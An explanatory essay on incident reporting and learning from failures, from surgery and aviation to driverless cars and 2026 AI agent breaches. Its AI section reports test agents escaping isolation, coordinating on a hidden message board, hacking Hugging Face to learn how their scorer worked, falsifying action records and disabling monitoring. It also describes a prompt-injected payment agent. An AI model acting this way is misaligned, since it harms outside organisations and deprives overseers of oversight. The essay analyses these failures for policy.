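Suppose a surgeon loses one patient in a hundred, purely by chance, and never improves. If her record is divided into stretches that each end with a death, her total of past successes within each stretch is highest when the patient dies, so the method estimates that successes make further deaths more likely. To fit the whole record, it must then estimate that each death makes further deaths less likely. Running totals also drift upwards over time, which invalidates the usual test of whether a result could be due to chance. In the paper's simulations, which contained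 no learning, the method reported a significant effect about half the time instead of the expected 5 per cent.

The paper lists the airline and launch studies, and related work on heart surgeons, among those that used such methods. It does not claim to refute them, since each differs in its details. The quiz experiments do not have this problem, and Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding is probably less vulnerable to it because it concerns the variety of causes and uses only the previous three years.

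In American liver transplant records, a test of whether a death changes the odds for the next few patients gave no sign that transplant centres learned from deaths. Among 111,719 transplants between 1989 and 2011, a patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher if the previous patient at the centre had died within a day, against a usual risk of about 1.1 per cent, though the margin of error was wide. This test is safer than the usual method, which found strong evidence of learning in the same records but about twice as much in random data made to look like them.

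This does not prove that the centres learned nothing. A hospital may take months to change a procedure, and the test covered only the next ten operations. A tired team or a run of poor organs could also cause two deaths in a row. But the result is consistent with what people inside organisations have told researchers. Amy Edmondson of Harvard, whom the paper cites, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 per cent. Edmondson thinks that many failures go unreported for this reason.

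### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter flying along the Potomac River collided with an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Aviation's reporting systems, the most admired of any industry, had been recording close encounters at that airport for years.

The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA held these records. Other data, some of it from voluntary reports, showed that at least once a month since 2011 a helicopter near the airport had set off an airliner's collision alarm, which signals the pilot to climb or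 descend.

In its final report, published in early 2026, the Board put much of the blame on the FAA. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. A helicopter at the route's maximum permitted height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The Board also criticised the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. One contributing factor it listed was that the FAA, aircraft operators and others did not share and analyse data effectively.

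The danger in these 15,214 records is easier to see after a crash. Aircraft pass close to one another every day near a busy airport, and most of these encounters were probably routine. But the 85 closest come to about two a month, few enough for one analyst to read about each of them. The instruments had detected the problem, and the failure came afterwards, when someone had to recognise a pattern and move the route. The FAA closed the relevant stretch to most helicopters within weeks of the collision, so the repair was not especially difficult.

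An AI company could easily repeat this. Sidhu and colleagues point out that staff must check the alerts from automated monitors, and that this may become harder as systems grow. A developer whose monitors flagged 15,000 odd actions by its agents would need someone who could pick out the worst 85 and had the authority to act on them.

### Crash reports without miles

Automated driving is the closest existing model for compulsory reporting of AI failures. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had one day to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing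 a tow.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the serious crashes. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, and a minor crash involving a driverless car has to be reported only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the number of reports falls after that date, it may therefore be only because fewer crashes have to be reported.

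The reports are good for spotting patterns that warrant an inquiry, such as several cars hitting parked fire engines or crashes happening in fog or low sun. But investigators can't use them to tell which system is safer, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has four times as many crashes as one with 5 in 1 million, but less than half the crash rate.

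Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. In about the first ten months of reporting, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Honda for 90. Teslas send data to the company automatically after many crashes, while other manufacturers often depend on customer complaints. A company that monitors its cars closely therefore looks worse than one that doesn't.

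Researchers can compare a company's crash rate with that of human drivers when the company publishes its mileage. Waymo does this for its driverless taxis, and in 2025 its researchers reported that across 56.7 million miles the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in a favourable result, but outsiders can check its crashes against the compulsory reports.

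Crash reports can also show whether a repair worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings for drivers using Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because cars with the new software were still crashing. Without continuing reports, NHTSA might have considered the matter closed once Tesla sent out the update.

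### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging, though some of its employees knew about it by the next morning. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had played a video of the crash in meetings with officials without explaining what it showed. A poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the end of the video.

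Cruise's fines were modest, and far smaller than its other losses. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge, admitting that it had filed a false report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and Cruise took those cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business.

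The repair went fairly well. Engineers found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Because recall notices are public, other developers could read about the fault and check their own cars. A company may thus be able to find and fix a fault while misleading its regulators.

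The company was large enough to afford all three penalties for misreporting, but losing its permits stopped its taxis. SB 53 does not require AI developers to hold a permit, so California would have nothing comparable to withdraw if a developer filed a misleading report.

### Counting AI incidents

Most AI systems fall outside any reporting rule, so researchers rely on public databases that collect incidents from the news. These databases now contain thousands of entries, but a rising total doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the total depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm anyone records.

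An incident database can gain more entries from one year to the next even though a chatbot has become safer. Suppose people have 1 million conversations with the chatbot in one year, 100 of them do harm, and journalists report 10 per cent of those. The database gains 10 entries. The next year people have 5 million conversations, 300 do harm, and journalists, now more interested, report 20 per cent. The database gains 60 entries, six times as many, although the rate of harmful conversations has fallen from 100 to 60 per million.

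Mengesha and colleagues would classify this as "mitigating", their term for wider use with less harm per use. The label makes sense to an engineer who wants to know whether the safeguards are improving, but a victim might object that three times as many people were hurt. Both the harm per use and the increase in people hurt matter, and neither can be calculated from the count of 60 alone.

Databases built from news also favour dramatic events and stories in English over slow or widely spread harm. Researchers could still trust the trend if that bias stayed constant, but a single press release can distort it. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for American conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. Three of the 12 described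 many cases at once, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the apparent increase therefore came from a different kind of source, and a company that had published no figures would have looked far safer.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is wider than a factor of a hundred. They also warn against treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened. Compulsory reports could help with both problems, provided the developer also had to report how many people used the system and for what.

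### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would think important, and can face lawsuits if they mislead. Their filings therefore offer a rough way to see whether a failure changes what a company admits about its products. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings that the companies involved made before and afterwards. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

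In half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that kind of risk beforehand and did not mention it in its next filing. Companies that had not mentioned the risk before an incident added it afterwards in only 9 per cent of cases. In another 845 incidents, the company mentioned the risk both before and after, and the table shows what happened to the wording.

| Company's response after the incident | Incidents | Share |
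|---|---|---|
| Left the passage unchanged | 378 | 45 per cent |
| Reworded it without adding anything about the risk | 368 | 44 per cent |
| Added something about the risk in general | 66 | 8 per cent |
| Referred to the technology, product or harm involved | 23 | 2.7 per cent |
| Reported the incident itself | 10 | 1.2 per cent |

Companies mentioned the relevant risk for 67 per cent of technical failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because technical failures cost the company money, while harm spread across the public rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. This supports the case for full liability.

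The share of incidents that the filings miss altogether fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies began to list many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. This looks more like lawyers adding standard warnings than companies learning from their own failures.

These figures measure what companies acknowledge, and a company can repair a fault without changing its filings. The study also leaves out companies that were unlisted, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, an engineer at another company would learn very little from these filings.

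Allmendinger and colleagues mention some real changes. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They attribute these changes, like the Cruise recall, to pressure from courts, regulators or the press rather than to the filings.

Disclosure to investors can work better than this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at American mines fell after companies had to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government had already published those records elsewhere, but the new rule put specific numbers in front of investors, whom the managers cared about. A general warning that AI "may" cause harm gives investors nothing to ask about.

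### Who can fix an AI system

Cruise owned both the cars and the software, so it was responsible for fixing the fault it found. Responsibility for an AI agent is often divided. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups, which can all contribute to a single failure: how developers built and trained the agent, the circumstances of its use, and its mistakes in understanding or carrying out its task.

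In the earlier example of the agent that paid a fraudster, the developer could have made the model better at ignoring instructions hidden in an invoice. The business that used the agent could have required a person to approve large payments. A software company that connected the agent to the bank could have limited how much it could spend. Each might reasonably expect one of the others to fix the problem, and a report that described only the loss would not show who should. Public databases help little, because they seldom contain the agent's logs or written reasoning.

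Checking the repair is also harder than it is for a car. If the developer blocks the exact wording that the fraudster used, the fraudster can try another. The developer would need to test the new version against many variations and check that the agent still pays genuine invoices. Someone outside the company should be able to repeat those tests, as NHTSA can with a car repaired under a recall. To confirm that the repair removed the cause, the tester would also have to run the old version, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

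## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 revealed, and to whom

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

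### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI published a chronology on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May it was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team removed exposed passwords and other credentials, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. The team's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, which the rebuild happened to erase.

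By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Hugging Face's timeline as cited by Dubach. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI staff connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

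Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell which company's model was behind them. OpenAI could have identified the model but did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. If the agents had carried a mark identifying their operator, as GovAI recommends, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack.

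The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. In OpenAI's August account, however, its own alert came first, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public announcement may have helped OpenAI make the connection, which would partly reconcile the two versions.

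The agents' activity in May was a near miss, and OpenAI passed on only part of what it could have learned from it and the outage. By 8 July it had told JFrog, which makes the software behind the overloaded service, about a flaw the agents had exploited, so JFrog could work on a fix for its other customers. But the leaders handling the outage had not understood the more important lesson, that agents OpenAI had tried to keep apart were working together.

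### What the August investigations established

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

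About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks began to look for a way to cheat, and shared what they found.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test in its datasets. METR later found that the agents already had a way to work out the codes. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the codes honestly. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

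A developer who believed the first of the two explanations might only have hidden the answers better, but the second is a reason to remove impossible tasks or to reward agents for reporting that they can't do one. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Other developers that use ExploitGym can now check for the same problem without first suffering a breach of their own.

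OpenAI also acknowledged not running its usual monitors, which scan an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. It estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight and does not show what the July version would have caught. OpenAI also reports that models can become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they run with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, but it had deliberately reduced its safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do.

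METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several of the questions that matter most for deciding fault: the earlier warnings from training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and its planned repairs. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

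The investigators therefore did not establish whether training had taught the agents to behave this way. OpenAI thinks it may have. Elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced it. METR has since called for independent investigations to test explanations like this and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR accepts these investigations could take weeks or months, and that shorter inquiries could establish the basic facts.

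### Incidents at Anthropic and in Australia

Anthropic said that its Claude models had also escaped their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations, as Engadget notes. The company disclosed this on 30 July, and the misconfigured tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

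California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The access involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report of it in September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

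The table counts the days from the start of each event to its disclosure.

| Event | Date | Detection | Disclosure | Days between | Outside investigation | Deployed or under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May, by an OpenAI team | August | 67 to 92 | Outside METR's scope | In training |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; 19 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 and 10 | METR, with limited scope; California's attorney general | Under test |
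| Access to Australian government data | June | Unclear | September, to the government | 63 to 121 | Part of California's lawsuit | In development or testing, according to the state |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | In September California's attorney general was examining the company's safety | Under test |

The number of days combines the time a company took to notice a failure with the time it then took to disclose it. OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face and two more to disclose it. In May, someone at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour almost at once, but the public did not hear of it until August. For the other two incidents, the dates of detection are unclear, so it is hard to tell whether the companies needed better monitoring or a stronger reason to disclose.

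AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the breached companies, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules.

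These incidents happened during training and testing, not in products that customers were using, yet they still affected outsiders. The usual argument for tolerating early failures, that some faults appear only after release, therefore does not apply to them. Hugging Face could at least see the damage and ask for help, but a person whose data was on one of the Australian websites probably would not have known that an American company was testing a model.

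### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it quarantined the model mainly responsible for the breach, paused some of its training, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It began building more isolated test environments with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them.

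OpenAI's most direct response to the missed warnings has been to set clearer rules about who must hear of a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In May, a team had seen odd behaviour, but the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. After a severe alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

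METR did not assess these repairs, and at least one of the safeguards proved fallible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rule about how quickly staff respond to alerts does not help if the agent can suppress them. OpenAI found this problem itself, which suggests that it kept checking after the publicity faded.

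OpenAI also changed how it discloses failures. On 16 September it published a framework in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It can drop the promise if keeping it becomes expensive, but a regulator or a customer can now hold the company to it.

### How the reporting rules applied

California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold, and the law's wording helps explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic.

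SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer is more open to dispute. METR found that agents had worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. A lawyer for the state could say that these agents were evading monitoring. OpenAI could answer that they were trying to fool a scorer, and that such minor changes did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Companies will seldom report promptly if their duty to report depends on such fine distinctions.

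OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. But GovAI notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The notice may have been useful to EU officials without helping another company running the same test.

OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring during training and testing, and called for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not regard the framework as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

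### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general were able to act without SB 53. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena in October. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters describes as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

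Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state is treating the danger as what economists call an externality. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

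Much of the argument is about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI had already seen its agents reach the internet in May, so it may struggle to argue that nobody could have expected them to do so again in July. But it could still say that the attack on another company went well beyond anything the earlier signs had suggested.

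OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including by publishing independent reports, and would continue to cooperate with Bonta's office. Bonta's lawsuit, however, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Bonta also says the company failed to give details of dozens of other incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher).

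The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, along with civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. Complying with the order could cost OpenAI far more. Neither the order nor the penalties would pay Hugging Face for cleaning up its systems, so it would probably need its own claim or a settlement to recover that cost.

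On 22 November Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### What the four views would have predicted

People who favor tolerating some failures would have expected early trials to teach lessons worth more than the damage. The breach partly supports this view, since nobody died and every developer can read about the impossible tasks and missing monitors. But the smaller failures in May did not prevent the larger one in July, because the warning did not reach the right people. OpenAI also ran these tests under ordinary liability law, so it needed no special leniency to begin them. The companies its agents broke into had not agreed to take part.

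Supporters of full liability would have expected the threat of paying for harm to make OpenAI careful. The company spent money on isolation and monitoring but did not use the monitors on these tests. It may have expected to pay little for harm to outsiders, or it may have underestimated the danger. Higher damages would address the first problem directly, but would address the second only if they led OpenAI to investigate the danger more thoroughly.

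There is better support for the prediction that legal pressure brings out facts. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in detail in August, appears to have been one failure among many. Readers of that account alone could not have known how many there were.

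In July, OpenAI admitted responsibility and later published a long account, apparently without any legal protection for doing so. This is only weak evidence against the view that fear of liability keeps companies quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and law enforcement had a report of it. OpenAI had good reason to think that someone would trace the agents. Its October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring is stronger evidence, since outsiders would have struggled to discover that themselves.

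Advocates of compulsory reporting would have predicted that companies would be slow to warn one another without a legal duty, and the delays in the table fit that prediction. Compulsory reporting also had its first serious test, and in California it failed because legislators had set the reporting threshold too high. A duty to report near misses might have required OpenAI to tell the state about its agents in May. That would have helped only if the people who saw the behaviour had recognised it as a near miss and officials had read the report before July.

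### Whether the lawsuit will discourage the next disclosure

Part of the state's case comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cites the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report from about a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The federal statute that keeps the accident board's conclusions out of damages suits does not cover OpenAI's own publications or a private report such as METR's. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that disclosing problems gives prosecutors evidence.

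But the lawsuit also makes silence riskier, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing his investigation. Suppose a developer discovers a failure that outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding. Publishing it would bring $6 million in legal costs. If the developer stays silent and outsiders find the failure, it will pay $20 million for the failure and $30 million for hiding it. Silence then costs $5 million on average, so the developer says nothing. If the penalty for hiding the failure were $50 million, silence would cost $7 million on average and the developer would publish. The effect of the California case therefore depends partly on whether the court punishes the breach more harshly than any concealment it finds.

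The lawsuit is less likely to deter a developer from admitting to a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because outsiders would probably trace it anyway.

Companies might also respond by making fewer promises. The state's unfair competition claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safety before the breach, so a developer could reduce the risk of a similar claim by saying less about its safeguards while still reporting its failures. Customers would then know less about how a company tests its models, but other developers could still learn the technical lessons from its failures.

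It is too early to tell which of these responses is happening, because the lawsuit was filed only in mid-November. Until then, OpenAI kept disclosing problems under growing legal pressure. It published its disclosure framework in September, the month Bonta announced his investigation, then made its October disclosure and later released the research report. The pressure may have encouraged this, since a company under investigation benefits from looking cooperative. But before the lawsuit, OpenAI had not seen the state use those disclosures against it in court.

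METR's report contains more direct evidence that fear of discouraging disclosure affects what people write. Its investigators say they knew a critical report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the concern had already shaped their report almost three months before California sued.

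If the lawsuit does make companies more cautious, they may leave more out, as happened when cybersecurity lawyers stopped asking for written reports after the Capital One ruling. OpenAI's August account includes the damaging admission that an internal team had seen some of the agents' behaviour in late May. A more cautious company could disclose the next breach just as quickly but omit such an admission.

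## How much harm a lesson can justify

When a company leaves out the fact that explains a failure, other companies may repeat it. Multiplying three numbers gives a rough value for telling them:

value of the lesson = expected repeats × harm per repeat × share of repeats that disclosure prevents

Suppose a fault in an AI agent costs one company's customers $10 million. If nobody else hears about the fault, the same failure will happen at five other companies, one a month, and cost $10 million each time. These companies need a little over two months to read a report and repair their agents, so the report prevents only the last three failures. The lesson is therefore worth 3 × $10 million = $30 million.

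The share is the hardest number to estimate. Wei and Heim cite research which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. If the share were 10 per cent instead of 60, the lesson in the example would be worth only $5 million. The comparison is loose, because those laws may have worked by frightening companies into better security, without teaching anyone anything. But 60 per cent looks optimistic for a rule that only requires reports to be sent to an office.

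A lesson worth $30 million can justify spending up to that much on reports, investigations and the repairs that follow, but it doesn't excuse the $10 million that customers have already lost. Other companies can learn just as much from the failure whether or not the company responsible compensates those customers.

Compensating victims conflicts with learning from a failure only if the duty to pay makes the company hide it. Even then, if other people gain $30 million from the lesson, they could pay the victims $10 million and still be $20 million better off. Anyone who wants to leave the victims unpaid has to explain why the victims, rather than the people who benefit, should bear the loss.

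### When a company that reports must also pay its victims

Kaplow and Shavell showed that a regulator can get companies to report by fining them slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. But discounting compensation in the same way would take the difference from the victims.

In the example, suppose outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of discovering the failure if the company doesn't report it. A company that reports pays its victims $10 million and no fine. A company that stays silent and gets caught pays the same $10 million plus a $20 million fine, so silence costs it 0.25 × $30 million = $7.5 million on average. This is less than the $10 million it would pay if it reported, so it stays silent even though the regulator would waive the whole fine. The victims then receive only $2.5 million on average.

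If H is the harm, p the chance of discovery and F the fine for concealment, the company reports when p × (H + F) exceeds H. The fine must therefore exceed H × (1 − p) / p, which is $30 million in this case. The table gives this threshold for other values of p.

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed to make a $10 million failure worth reporting |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $190 million |
| 10 per cent | $90 million |
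| 25 per cent | $30 million |
| 50 per cent | $10 million |
| 91 per cent | about $1 million |

With a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the company would expect to save money by disclosing the incident only if it thought it had at least a 91 per cent chance of being caught hiding it.

Better detection reduces the fine a regulator needs. With the fine still at $20 million, the company would report once the chance of discovery rose above one in three. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by making developers preserve forensic records (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). IAPS suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could look for misreporting, and that the law could punish negligent misreporting as well as deliberate lies. If the law punished only deliberate lies, a company could protect itself by not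 looking closely at its own logs.

Some companies also have reason to report because early action limits the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied violations whose effects the violator can partly clean up. A company that keeps quiet cleans up only if the authorities catch it, so the state has more to gain from reports than the theory of fines alone suggests. In the example, suppose a thief has moved the customers' $10 million through several banks, and a prompt warning would let the banks freeze $4 million of it. Reporting then costs the company $6 million, less than the $7.5 million it expects to lose by staying silent.

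This works only when the company needs outside help. If it could recover the $4 million by changing a few passwords, it would do that and still say nothing.

### Sharing the cost through a fund

A compensation fund can make reporting cheaper for a company than staying silent, without an enormous fine. Suppose a company that reports pays its victims $7 million and the fund pays them the other $3 million. The victims recover everything they lost, and the company prefers to report because staying silent would cost it $7.5 million. The fund spends $3 million, and everyone else gains a lesson worth $30 million.

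The company's incentive to prevent the failure hardly changes, because it now expects to lose $7 million instead of $7.5 million. The fund weakens that incentive more for an honest company that would have reported the failure anyway and paid the full $10 million. If most companies were already honest, the fund would mainly reduce what they pay when they are careless.

Such funds have precedents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the no-fault schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants didn't have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, and the schemes covered conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Under the original Price-Anderson Act in the United States, nuclear reactor operators bought private insurance up to a ceiling of $50 million to $65 million, and the federal government covered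 them for damage above it.

Both precedents use public money to cover private risks. Tran finds considerable support among scholars for no-fault compensation for AI, but far less for government underwriting. Vaccination protects the whole population during a pandemic, whereas private companies develop AI mainly for profit, so a public fund could make taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran thinks state backing is easier to defend when a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it, for instance by running a regulatory sandbox.

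Developers could pay for the fund themselves. If ten of them each contributed $1 million a year, the fund could cover its $3 million share of three failures a year. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones. Charging a developer more after each reported failure would address that objection, but it would add another penalty for reporting. The fund would do better to base contributions on inspections of each company's safeguards, or to raise them only for failures that outsiders discovered.

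For the largest harms, no fine for concealment can deter it. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, so with a 25 per cent chance of discovery, concealment costs it at most $5 billion on average. If reporting meant paying $10 billion, the company would be better off hiding its part in the disaster, however large the fine.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks of this kind, ideally from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses only to insure itself. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though that company did not fund the research.

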